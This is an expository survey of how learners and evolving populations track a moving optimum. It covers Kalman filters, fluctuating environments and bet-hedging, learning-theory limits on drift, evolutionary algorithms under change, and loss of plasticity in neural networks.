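Suppose that the optimum takes a random walk whose steps have variance q, and that each observation y equals the optimum plus an error of variance r. For every new observation, the filter does four things:

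1. It adds the uncertainty due to drift: P⁻ = P + q.
2. It computes the gain: K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r).
3. It moves the estimate: x becomes x + K(y − x).
4. It reduces the uncertainty: P = (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain K is the response rate s, recalculated at each step. It is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the observation, and close to 0 when the estimate is much more certain.

If r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the optimum typically moves 0.01 per step. A filter that starts with a very uncertain estimate, P = 100, has gains of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.33 in its first three steps. The gain falls to about 0.10 at the tenth step and 0.013 at the hundredth, then levels off at 0.01, the value of Δ/σ. At first the filter averages all its observations equally, as a learner should for a fixed optimum. The gain stops falling when drift adds as much uncertainty at each step as an observation removes. If q were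 zero, the gain would keep falling towards zero.

When the movements and errors are Gaussian and the filter has the right values of q and r, no method using the same observations has a lower mean squared error. If the optimum follows a trend, an engineer can add its speed as a second unknown. The filter then estimates the speed and extrapolates, which removes the lag if the speed is constant. Larger steps can't remove the lag, because they only make the learner react faster to movement that has already happened.

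The method depends on knowing q and r. The final gain is roughly √(q/r), so underestimating q by a factor of 100 makes the gain ten times too small. In the example, that raises the error from 0.01 to about 0.05. With many parameters, P becomes a matrix with one entry for every pair. A neural network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries, which is why its trainers use gradient descent and choose a learning rate.

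### When the drift is unknown

The cube-root rule also requires knowing the noise and the drift, but engineers seldom know how fast the optimum will move. One remedy is to run several learners at once. In Khodadadian's version, the learners use step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on down to about 1/T, where T is the number of time steps. For 1,000 time steps, this takes 11 learners. The combined prediction is a weighted average of the learners' predictions, and those whose recent predictions were closer to the target gain weight.

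Over the whole period, the total squared error of the combined prediction exceeds that of the best single tracker by at most 8B² ln(n), where n is the number of trackers and B is the radius of a region known to contain the target. If the target stays within a radius of 1 for 100,000 steps, the excess is at most about 0.0002 per step. If it moves steadily by 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps, it travels 10 units, so B must be at least 5. The bound on the excess is then 0.48 per step, more than five times the error bound of 0.088 for a well-tuned tracker. The guarantee is therefore useful for a target that moves within a limited region, but weak for one that follows a long trend.

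To score the trackers, the method also needs an extra observation of the target at each step that is correct on average. Khodadadian points out that a learner with such observations could smooth them directly, and that earlier methods for forecasting a single quantity adapt to unknown drift without them. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how much the combination helps in practice.

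## Fluctuating environments: when following beats standing still

An adapter that stays put does badly if the optimum drifts away for good. But many environments vary around a stable average, as rainfall does from year to year. An adapter can then stay at the average, and the optimum will return to it. Whether following the optimum works better depends mostly on how closely each environment resembles the one before.

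### How much correlation following needs

Let the optimum θ vary around zero with variance V_θ. An adapter that stays at zero has a mean squared lag of V_θ. The simple tracker's state x is a weighted average of past optima, and if successive optima are independent, it contains no information about the next one. Its own variance, sV_θ/(2 − s), is then simply added to the variance of the optimum:

E(L²) = V_θ + sV_θ/(2 − s) = 2V_θ/(2 − s).

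Following therefore always makes the lag worse, by 5% at s = 0.1 and by 100% at s = 1. Tufto (2015), in *Genetic evolution, plasticity and bet-hedging as adaptive responses*, finds the same extra variance for an evolving population. He credits Lande and Shannon, who published a theory of fluctuating optima in 1996, with noticing that evolution is harmful in this case.

Now let successive optima have correlation ρ, so that optima j steps apart have correlation ρ^j. The tracker's state then has a covariance with the current optimum of

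C = sρV_θ/(1 − ρ(1 − s)).

The update rule gives the variance of x as [sV_θ + 2(1 − s)C]/(2 − s). The mean squared lag is V_θ plus this variance minus 2C, which simplifies to

E(L²) = 2(V_θ − C)/(2 − s) = 2(1 − ρ)V_θ/[(2 − s)(1 − ρ(1 − s))].

This is smaller than V_θ only if 2C > sV_θ. Putting in C and dividing by sV_θ gives 2ρ > 1 − ρ(1 − s), or

ρ > 1/(3 − s).

With s = 1, the tracker copies the last optimum, so its lag is the difference between two successive optima. The mean square of that difference is 2(1 − ρ)V_θ, which is below V_θ when ρ > 1/2, in agreement with the formula. For very small s, following adds about sV_θ(1 + ρ)/(2(1 − ρ)) to the mean squared lag through the variance of x and removes about 2sV_θρ/(1 − ρ) through the covariance. The reduction is larger than the increase when 4ρ > 1 + ρ, or ρ > 1/3.

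| Correlation, ρ | E(L²)/V_θ at s = 0.1 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The best response rate is zero up to ρ = 1/3 and (3ρ − 1)/(2ρ) above that. This gives a rate of 0.25 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.94 at ρ = 0.9. These figures assume the adapter observes each optimum exactly. If its observations have an error variance as large as V_θ, even a very slow tracker does better than standing still only when the correlation is above 1/2.

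The threshold also depends on the tracker lacking information about the mean. An adapter with access to both the mean and ρ could move to ρ times the last optimum, which gives a mean squared lag of (1 − ρ²)V_θ. Any nonzero correlation would therefore reduce the mean squared lag below V_θ, though by only 9% at ρ = 0.3.

### Regular cycles

Suppose the optimum follows a sine wave of amplitude A, as it might through the seasons. Here ω is the wave's angular frequency, 2π divided by the number of steps in a cycle, and not the width of a fitness curve. In continuous time, the lag changes at the rate

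dL/dt = Aω cos(ωt) − sL,

and settles into a wave with amplitude

Aω/√(s² + ω²).

If the cycle is slow (ω much smaller than s), the lag's amplitude is close to Aω/s, the optimum's top speed divided by the response rate, as for a steady trend. If the cycle is fast, the amplitude is close to A, because the tracker averages over the cycle and hardly moves. With s = 0.1, the amplitude is 0.06A for a cycle of 1,000 steps, 0.71A for 63 steps and 0.99A for 10 steps.

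In continuous time, following a cycle never does worse than standing still. But real updates come in steps, and the optimum has already moved by the time each one happens. A stepwise tracker with s = 0.1 does slightly worse than standing still on any cycle shorter than about 20 steps. If the optimum alternates between two values, the tracker's lag is 2/(2 − s) times A.

Bürger and Krall report simulations in which the optimum swung by twice the width of the fitness curve. At the extremes, an individual suited to the average had a 13.5% chance of surviving. Each adult had five offspring, so such individuals left fewer than one survivor each at those times, but they more than made up for it during the rest of the cycle. Extra genetic variance brought no benefit when the cycle was fast. In that case, it makes sense for a population to "stay where it is and wait", provided it doesn't become dangerously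 small in the meantime. When the cycle was of intermediate length, populations whose genes recombined freely lasted much longer than asexual ones because they had more genetic variance and could increase it further.

### What fluctuations cost a population

Fluctuations reduce a population's average growth rate by

E(L²)/(2(V_s + σ_g²)),

which Chevin and Bridle call the stochastic lag load. Take the example population with s = 0.024, V_s + σ_g² = 21 and r_max = 0.2, and let the optimum vary with a standard deviation of 2. The load is 0.096 if successive optima are independent and 0.029 if their correlation is 0.99.

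This load adds to any load from a trend. Independent fluctuations of this size use up almost half of the population's spare growth, which lowers its critical rate from 0.069 to about 0.050. With a correlation of 0.99, the critical rate falls only to 0.064. In simulations that Bürger and Lynch published in 1995, adding mild independent fluctuations to a trend shortened the average time to extinction by a factor of ten or more. According to Bürger and Krall, the reduction was greatest for populations that would otherwise have lasted thousands of generations.

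Correlation thus lowers the average load, but it also makes bad years come in runs. Uncorrelated years give most populations a similar mix of good and bad, but when years are correlated, one population may go through a long stretch of large lags while another happens to avoid them. Chevin, Cotto and Ashander (2017), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Demography under a Fluctuating Optimum Phenotype*, worked out how much population sizes differ as a result.

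Their formula can be applied to a version of the example population that can't evolve, so that correlation can't reduce its lag. The average load is then 0.095 whatever the correlation. After 50 generations of unrestricted growth, one standard deviation in population size is a factor of 2.6 if the optima are independent and 16 if ρ = 0.9. Very small populations are also more common than very large ones, because no population can grow faster than one that is always at its optimum, but there is no such limit on how badly a population can do.

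When a population does evolve, the two effects oppose each other, and Chevin and colleagues note that better tracking can even reduce the spread. In their main example of evolutionary rescue, the optimum jumped by 4 units and then fluctuated. By about generation 30, when the typical population was at its smallest, population sizes differed by several orders of magnitude. Increasing the variance of the optimum from 1 to 4 nearly doubled the peak probability of falling below a critical size. Stronger correlation raised this peak only slightly but kept populations in danger for longer.

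In separate simulations from *Quantitative Trait Evolution and Environmental Change*, positively correlated noise left the average load unchanged but almost doubled its variance between runs, although this increase disappeared when selection was weak. But Chevin and Bridle point out that correlated noise can improve the odds of rescue when a typical population is almost certain to die out, because a few populations will have a run of mild years.

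### Keeping several types at once

A population that can't follow the optimum can still prepare for more than one environment. For example, an annual desert plant might live where each year is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of earlier years. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant has a 90% chance of surviving the year.

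| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 35% | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Growth multiplies from year to year, so the plant's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean. If all seeds germinate, the plant has the highest arithmetic mean growth but dies out in the first bad year. If none germinate, its population shrinks by 10% a year. If 35% germinate, it grows by about 8% a year.

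Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines it as a strategy that raises a genotype's geometric mean fitness while lowering its arithmetic mean. A genotype can do this by producing several types or one cautious type that does tolerably well every year. Delayed germination is the classic case, and *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes it as clearly demonstrated in Sonoran Desert plants.

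Microbes may hedge similarly. When experimenters switch genetically identical yeast cells from glucose to maltose, a substantial fraction stop growing and do not resume during the experiment. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* models the population as a mixture of specialists. The best mixture never contains more than two types of cell, even when the model allows a continuous range. The model shows only that hedging could explain the arrested cells, so it is weaker evidence than the field studies of desert plants.

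*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* emphasizes that the highest geometric mean fitness doesn't guarantee the best chance of survival. A small population can die out in an early run of bad years, even if it would have grown well over centuries.

For a trait with a bell-shaped fitness curve, hedging by producing a wider range of types is advantageous only if the variance of the optimum exceeds the squared width of the curve, a condition James Bull derived in 1987. In the example population, whose fitness curve has a squared width of 20, the optimum would need a standard deviation of at least 4.5. Tufto extended the condition to populations that partly follow their optimum. For them, the condition applies to the variance of the remaining lag, so successful tracking makes hedging less useful. In one of his examples, the optimum's variance was three times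 the squared width, and hedging evolved only when the environment's correlations over time faded within about three generations.

### What offspring should inherit

Some differences within a population pass from parent to offspring, while others arise anew in each generation, as when one seed germinates and its sibling stays dormant. Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, calculated which kind of variation gives an asexual population the fastest long-run growth. In their simplest model, the mean trait follows the tracker's equation, with s set by the amount of heritable variation.

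How much variation is best depends on the correlation ρ and on the ratio of V_θ to the squared width of the fitness curve. When the ratio is below 1 and ρ is low, a population does best with no variation. When the ratio is above 1 and ρ is below 1/3, it does best if individuals differ but their offspring don't inherit the differences. Heritable variation is worthwhile only when ρ is above 1/3, which is also the threshold above which very slow tracking beats standing still.

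If the optimum fluctuates only a little, heritable variation needs a stronger correlation to be beneficial, because it also adds to the standing load. When V_θ/V_s is 0.5, for example, ρ must exceed 0.6. This agrees with a condition that Brian Charlesworth derived in 1993 and Bürger and Krall restate: a little genetic variance raises average log fitness only if V_θ/V_s is greater than 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

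Inheritance carries information about past environments, but an organism may also sense its surroundings. Rivoire and Leibler asked how much weight each source should get. They solved the problem exactly for the limit of infinitely strong selection, where only individuals exactly at the optimum reproduce. Every parent's trait is then a perfect record of the last optimum, θ(t). Let the next optimum be ρθ(t) plus a random change of variance q, and let offspring receive a cue y that equals this next optimum plus an error of variance r. The best average trait for the offspring is

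(1 − K)ρθ(t) + Ky, where K = q/(q + r).

These are the gains of a Kalman filter. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.36. If the cue's error variance is also 0.36, then K = 0.5, so the inherited value gets a weight of 0.4 and the cue 0.5. If the error variance is nine times as large, K is 0.1 and the weights are 0.72 and 0.1. With ρ = 0, the inherited value gets no weight because it doesn't help predict the next environment.

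In the biological solution, the variance among offspring should equal the variance of the filter's error, which is 0.18 in the first example. Some offspring will then be at the next optimum wherever it falls. Gamblers call the same principle proportional betting, in which the stake on each outcome matches its probability. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (Yang, Kocher and Dill, 2025) reports a related result for populations whose members switch at random between two types. In one limit of the model, the best switching rates equal the rates at which the environment switches.

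The match with the Kalman filter is exact only for infinitely strong selection. When selection is weaker, many types survive each generation, so parents' traits no longer match the last optimum exactly. Rivoire and Leibler also leave out the resources needed to build and maintain sense organs or systems of inheritance, so their solution is best read as an upper limit on what a population could achieve.

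Populations spread over several places face a similar choice between spreading risk and following recent success. If conditions are uncorrelated from year to year, a population does best by redistributing itself between places immediately. *Fluctuating environments are sufficient to drive substantial variability in species abundance* (2026) shows that when conditions are correlated from year to year, slower migration is better, because more of the population stays where conditions have been good and are likely to remain so.

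### When is change too fast to adapt to?

A population that does well enough on average can go without adapting to environmental changes that are too fast to follow. Yang and colleagues conclude that changes that are too fast or too small "are not worth tracking". If conditions change faster than selection can act, the outcome depends mainly on each type's geometric mean fitness, according to *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*.

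Cycles closer to the population's response time are more dangerous. The example population takes about 42 generations to close most of a gap. The following figures are for this population when its optimum swings 4 standard deviations to either side.

| Generations per cycle | Amplitude of the lag | Average growth rate | Decline in each bad stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 24% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.03 | 85% |
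| 200 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.19 | none |

The fastest cycle has the highest average load, but each bad stretch ends before the population has shrunk much. With a cycle of 100 generations, the average growth rate is higher, yet the population loses 85% of its members twice per cycle. The population evolves too slowly to avoid the bad stretches, which last long enough to threaten it. Which cycle is worst therefore depends on the population's size, because a small population may die out in the first deep decline, while a large one can survive such declines if it grows well on average.

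Populations can find it even harder to adapt when the kind of fluctuation changes. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated populations under cycles of different lengths and predictability. When the cycles were unpredictable, populations tracked the slow ones. Under fast ones, they evolved a fixed trait suited to the average, or a mixture of types if a lifetime covered only part of the cycle. When cues were reliable and cycles fairly fast, populations evolved the ability to adjust to the cues.

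Botero and colleagues then changed the length or predictability of the cycles. Populations usually coped if their existing strategy still suited the new conditions, even when the change was large. If they needed a different strategy, many collapsed, including some whose environment had become more predictable. Switching strategies required changes in several genes at once, and the populations were shrinking before those genetic changes could spread.

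Standing still fails completely if the optimum never returns. Suppose the optimum takes a random walk whose steps have variance q. After t steps, an adapter that stands still has a mean squared lag of tq, which grows without limit. The tracker's mean squared lag levels off at q/(s(2 − s)), or 5.3q for s = 0.1, so the tracker is ahead from the sixth step on. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* argues that such wandering is probably common in nature, because fitness depends on many conditions that keep changing. It also finds that a wandering optimum can greatly increase a population's genetic variance, which would raise s and reduce the lag.

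## The fastest change any learner can keep up with

Following a wandering optimum is better than not adapting, but it always leaves some error. Learning theorists have worked out how small that error can be for any learner, even one with unlimited computing power. The error can't be reduced further because recent examples are few and older ones come from a world that has since changed.

### How far back to look

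Suppose a spam filter learns from only the last n emails. Let Δ be the most that the mix of emails and correct labels can change from one email to the next. Δ is a share of cases here, whereas in earlier sections it was a distance. If Δ = 0.0001, for example, the correct label can change for one email in 10,000 at each step.

The filter's excess error is how much more often it errs than the best rule it could have chosen. With few emails, a bad rule may look good by luck, which adds an error of about √(d/n). The oldest emails in the window are n steps out of date, which adds up to about nΔ. The total is

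√(d/n) + nΔ.

The number d, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, measures how complex the set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of cases to which those rules can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose each rule flags emails with more than a certain number of links. Such rules can flag or pass any single email, but no rule flags an email with three links and passes one with five, so d = 1. If the rules compare a weighted sum of nine features with a cutoff, d = 10. A more complex set of rules can fit more chance patterns in the sample, so the learner needs more data.

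For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the two errors are as follows.

| Window, n | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best window, n = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), and an error of about 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3). Staleness is then half the sampling error, just as the lag term is half the noise term at the best learning rate. The filter can therefore reach an accuracy of ε only if the drift Δ stays below about ε³/d, ignoring constants. This limit is 0.0001 for ε = 0.1 and d = 10, and halving ε makes it eight times smaller.

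No method can improve on the best window's error by more than a constant factor. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit Barve and Long with proving this in 1996 and prove a more general version. For any algorithm, some sequence of changes produces an error of the same order as the best window's with probability at least 1/8.

As a rough example, suppose a spam filter receives ten equally common kinds of email, and either 55% or 45% of each kind is spam. Guessing wrong about one kind lowers accuracy on that kind by 10 percentage points. The filter needs about 100 emails of a kind to tell 55% from 45% with any confidence, or about 1,000 emails in all. But at Δ = 0.0001, every kind can move from 55% to 45% within 1,000 emails, so the filter's evidence may be out of date by the time it has enough.

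### When some rule is always right

Learners can tolerate faster drift if the labels contain no noise and some rule in the set is always exactly right, though not always the same one. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, compare a learner in this situation to Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke up out of step with the world. They ask how long each nap could be if he woke briefly between naps to see one example.

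When the labels have no noise, a learner can rule out bad rules quickly. A rule that is wrong about 10% of emails has a 0.003% chance of getting 100 in a row right. The sampling error therefore shrinks roughly as d/n instead of √(d/n). Minimising d/n + nΔ gives a window of √(d/Δ) and an error of 2√(dΔ), so the tolerable drift is about ε²/d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this is 0.001, ten times the limit for noisy labels. The best window at that speed is 100 emails.

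Helmbold and Long's algorithm picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent examples. They proved that it tolerates drift up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Hanneke, Kanade and Yang report in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) that Long removed the logarithmic factor in 1999 with a different algorithm. Helmbold and Long also proved that no algorithm can tolerate drift of more than a constant times ε²/d for rules that divide cases by a flat boundary or enclose them in a box.

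An example with ten boundaries between spam and genuine email shows where this limit comes from. Beside each boundary is a band that contains 1% of all emails, so each band receives one email in 100 on average. At Δ = 0.001, the correct labels for a tenth of all emails can change within 100 steps, which is enough to reverse the labels in all ten bands. By then, on average, more than a third of the bands will not have received a single new email.

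These formulas show how the tolerable drift scales, but they don't give an exact speed. The proof that Hanneke and colleagues restate doesn't establish that failure is possible until Δ reaches e⁴ε²/d, which is 0.055 in this example, or 55 times the round figure of 0.001.

A learner with limited computing power can tolerate even less drift. Helmbold and Long's efficient method works whenever a computer can quickly find a rule that fits a set of examples perfectly, but it tolerates drift of only about ε²/(d² ln(1/ε)), or roughly 0.00004 in the example, again ignoring constants. Hanneke and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that closes most of the gap caused by limited computing power in one special case, flat boundaries through the centre of evenly spread data.

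### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The best window depends on Δ, which is hard to estimate because each email may come from a slightly different distribution, and one email reveals little about the distribution it came from. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids estimating Δ. It starts with a window of one example and then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates every rule's error rate on the newest n examples and on the newest 2n, and finds the largest difference between the two.
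2. If that difference is at most four times the sampling error expected from n examples, it doubles the window.
3. If the difference is larger, conditions have probably changed, and it keeps the window at n.

For many sets of rules, the algorithm can find the largest difference by training once on the newest 2n examples, with the labels of the newer half reversed, instead of checking the rules one by one.

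Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. If nothing changes, the window keeps doubling until the data run out, and the error keeps falling. A filter with a window fixed at 630 emails to guard against a Δ of 0.0001 would have a sampling error of about 0.13 even if nothing changed.

But the constants are large enough to matter. The two windows share half their examples, so their error rates can differ by at most 0.5. If the sampling error is √(d/n) and d = 10, four times that error stays above 0.5 until n passes 640. The algorithm therefore never stops at a window smaller than 1,024, given enough data. At Δ = 0.001 the best window is about 136 emails, so the algorithm would choose one far too large. Its guarantee is useful mainly when drift is slow and data are plentiful.

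Later work has refined the choice of window, which makes the limit easier to reach but doesn't remove it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates how often each of several categories occurs, and calculates the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) uses an adaptive window to quantify the uncertainty of predictions. There too, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3), and the algorithm does about as well without knowing Δ.

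### A budget for total change

Real change is often uneven, with long quiet periods between upheavals. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, therefore limit the total change over T steps instead of the change at each step. At each step the learner makes a choice and incurs a loss, and the loss for each choice may change from one step to the next. The largest such change at each step, summed over all steps, cannot exceed the variation budget, V.

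Besbes and colleagues compare the learner with someone who makes the best choice at every step, and the difference in total cost is the learner's dynamic regret. Many guarantees for learning algorithms instead compare the learner with the best single choice for the whole period, which is easier to match. In one of their examples, the best choice is 0 for the first half of the period and 1 for the second. The best fixed choice is ½, which costs 0.25 more per step than following the optimum, so a learner could match it and still track the change poorly.

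Their main result is that a learner can be sure of keeping up only if V grows more slowly than T. If V grows in proportion to T, every learner's worst-case regret does too, so its average performance never approaches that of the moving optimum. If V grows more slowly, some learners have an average regret that shrinks towards zero, even if the optimum never stops moving. For example, if the optimum moves by 1/√t at step t, the total change grows only as √T.

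The proof that no learner can do better uses an opponent who divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, the opponent tosses a coin to choose between two cost functions, which slope gently in opposite directions with steepness δ. The learner sees the slope only through noise of about size 1, so it needs about 1/δ² observations to tell which function it faces. The opponent ends the block after about that many steps. Nothing the learner found out in one block helps it in the next, and it loses about δ per step.

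Each change of function uses up about δ of the budget. With T steps in blocks of 1/δ², the total is about Tδ³. If the opponent spends the whole budget, then

δ = (V/T)^(1/3).

When V is proportional to T, the opponent can use the same δ indefinitely, and the average loss never shrinks. When V grows more slowly, the opponent must shrink δ over time. With V = 10, the average loss is about 0.1 over 10,000 steps and 0.02 over a million. This is roughly the cube root of V/T, the average drift per step, as in the window argument. If the loss functions are bowl-shaped and the learner observes their slope, small errors add little loss, and the average loss falls to about √(V/T).

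A learner can reach the cube-root rate by running an algorithm designed for a fixed world and restarting it every (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which is every 100 steps for V = 10 and T = 10,000. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) does equally well. Both methods need an estimate of V, and their guarantees weaken if the estimate is too low. In one setting that Besbes and colleagues analyse, if a learner is tuned for V = 1 over a million steps but the true V is 32, its guaranteed average regret is about 0.3, ignoring constants, instead of the 0.03 it would have with the correct V.

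When the budget grows in proportion to time, some average error remains in the worst case. Learning can still be useful, because this error may be small enough to tolerate if the drift per step is small.

### Mutation and selection as an algorithm

Computer scientists also use mutation and selection to solve optimization problems, and have proved how fast the optimum can move before such a program can no longer follow it. The simplest version, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy is at least as good. In the standard test problem, a string's fitness is the number of bits that match a target string. If the target never changes, the algorithm finds it in about n log n steps.

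Droste (2003), in *Analysis of the (1+1) EA for a Dynamically Bitwise Changing OneMax*, restates a threshold he had proved earlier for a target of n bits in which one random bit flips with probability p at each step. The expected time until the (1+1) EA first matches the whole target grows no faster than some fixed power of n only if p is at most of order log n/n. When every target bit can flip independently, the threshold is log n/n² per bit, which allows about the same total movement.

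The simple tracker helps explain this threshold. If j bits are wrong, the chance of correcting one without damaging another is about j/(en), where e ≈ 2.72, so the response rate is s = 1/(en). The target moves away by about k = p bits per step, so the lag settles near k/s = enp wrong bits. To match the target exactly from that distance, the algorithm needs a lucky run of corrections. The table gives approximate values for a 1,000-bit string, assuming each change flips a single bit.

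| Chance that the target moves, p | Typical number of wrong bits | Share of time with no wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 7% |
| 0.005 | 13 | 2 steps in a million |
| 0.05 | 100 | practically none |

In this approximation, the share of time at the exact target is about exp(−enp). If p = c log n/n, this share is n^(−ec), so the expected wait is polynomial. If p grows faster than log n/n, the wait eventually exceeds every polynomial. The survey *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) notes that Droste's result holds even if the target moves again before the algorithm can recover from the last change.

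Droste's threshold therefore marks the rate of change at which exact matches become too rare to wait for, unlike k_c, the rate beyond which a biological population dies out. In the last row of the table, the string still has about 90% of its bits right. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi, 2026) reports that Kötzing, Lissovoi and Witt later proved that the algorithm stays close to the moving target even at higher rates.

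Hasebe and colleagues found that a changing environment can make the algorithm fail even when the optimum never moves. In their problem, all n bits should always be 1, but their weights (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are shuffled at random at every step. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the algorithm keeps a mutation that corrects one important bit and damages two less important ones. The damage remains after the weights change. If the mutation rate is below about 1.59/n, the algorithm finds the optimum in about n log n steps. Above that rate, the time grows exponentially with n. At 3/n, the algorithm gets stuck with about 73% of the bits correct.

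### Where a population succeeds and a single lineage fails

The (1+1) algorithm keeps only one candidate, so it has no backup if that candidate becomes unfit. Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016) proved in *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* that this can make the algorithm fail. In their test problem, every string within a certain distance of the target has fitness 1, and all others have fitness 0. The target jumps by a fixed number of bits at intervals proportional to n, the length of the string.

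A single lineage that starts exactly at the target loses it in three stages:

1. All strings inside the region are equally fit, so selection doesn't hold the lineage near the centre. There are more ways to move away from the centre than towards it, and mutations carry the lineage to the edge.
2. When the target jumps, there is a substantial chance that the lineage ends up outside the region.
3. Outside, all strings are equally unfit, so the algorithm accepts every mutation. Random mutations carry the lineage further away, and it will probably not return within any practical time.

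Over a long run, the lineage spends only an exponentially small share of its time in the region. A population can avoid this because some members usually remain inside after a jump, and selection lets them produce the next generation. Let ρ be the chance that a mutated copy of a member inside the region is still inside when the next generation is complete. If only the fittest fraction f of the population reproduces, each parent has 1/f offspring on average, of which ρ/f remain inside. The population keeps up if ρ/f is greater than 1, which resembles the survival condition for biological populations.

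The proof requires strong selection. If the radius of the region is 10% of the string's length and the target jumps by one bit, the proof guarantees success when only about the fittest 3% reproduce. If the target jumps by two bits, fewer than one in 1,200 can reproduce. These conditions are sufficient, so weaker selection may also work.

The chance of losing the target falls exponentially as the population grows. But Dang and colleagues count each fitness evaluation as one time step, so a larger population takes longer to complete a generation, and the target may jump several times in the meantime. How often the target moves therefore limits the best population size. This limit applies to a computer that tests candidates one at a time, not to organisms that all live at once.

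The test problem is deliberately hard, because fitness doesn't indicate which direction leads back to the region once a string is outside it. In Droste's problem, every corrected bit raises fitness, so a single lineage can return. The proof therefore shows only that a population can be essential.

### Change that follows a pattern

These limits assume the worst sequence of changes allowed, so a learner may do much better when change is predictable. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the correct labels for two small groups of cases keep switching back and forth. The drift is Δ at every step, so a method that relies only on this figure uses a short window and guarantees an error of about Δ^(1/3), or 0.1 for Δ = 0.001. But past labels never differ from the current ones by more than Δ, however far back the learner looks, so an adaptive window can keep growing. With enough data, the error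 then falls to about Δ, or 0.001.

Regular cycles can also cancel out when a learner averages over a long enough window. In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026), simulated learners chose between options whose payoffs rose and fell in cycles. They had to notice when a different option became best on average, without reacting to the cycles. With windows of about one to twelve full cycles, they never switched by mistake in 20 runs. When the cycle length was unknown, short fixed windows caused mistaken switches, and long ones delayed the detection of real changes. A policy that doubled its window as needed avoided mistaken switches and detected real changes 27% faster on average than the long fixed window.

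A steady direction of change helps in a different way, because the learner can extrapolate. Besbes and colleagues note that the problems engineers solve with Kalman filters usually have a variation budget that grows in proportion to time. When the budget grows that fast, no learner can approach the optimum in the worst case. The filters still work because engineers know the form of the change, such as motion at a constant speed.

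A learner can also turn some changes into inputs, as a weather model does when it receives carbon dioxide levels. The limits then apply only to changes that those inputs don't predict. But the learner has to find the pattern from data, and if that pattern breaks, a filter that relies on it can do worse than a simple window.

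## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn

A deep neural network, which has several layers of units between input and output, may respond less readily to an error after a million updates than after ten. The limits on tracking described so far assume that this doesn't happen. Near an optimum, the network's response rate is s = ημ. The engineer sets the learning rate η, but the curvature μ depends on the network's weights, which change over long training. If s falls, the lag behind a steady trend, k/s, grows even though the optimum moves no faster.

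Loss of plasticity is a neural network's declining ability to learn new tasks. It is unrelated to phenotypic plasticity and differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones. A network that forgets can still follow a moving optimum, and may even benefit from dropping outdated knowledge, but a network that loses plasticity does badly on later tasks. Researchers disagree about how much loss of plasticity matters in practice, partly because Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found far less of it when tasks changed gradually.

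### Two thousand small tasks

Psychologists described the problem around 2000, but the current debate centres on *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024). They turned ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network trained for 250 passes on 1,200 photographs of two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and then had to tell the two apart in 200 new photographs. All the pairs came from the same 1,000 classes, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

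On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear classifier at some learning rates and worse at others. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, and in this test it started each task with fresh weights, so earlier tasks could not reduce its ability to learn.

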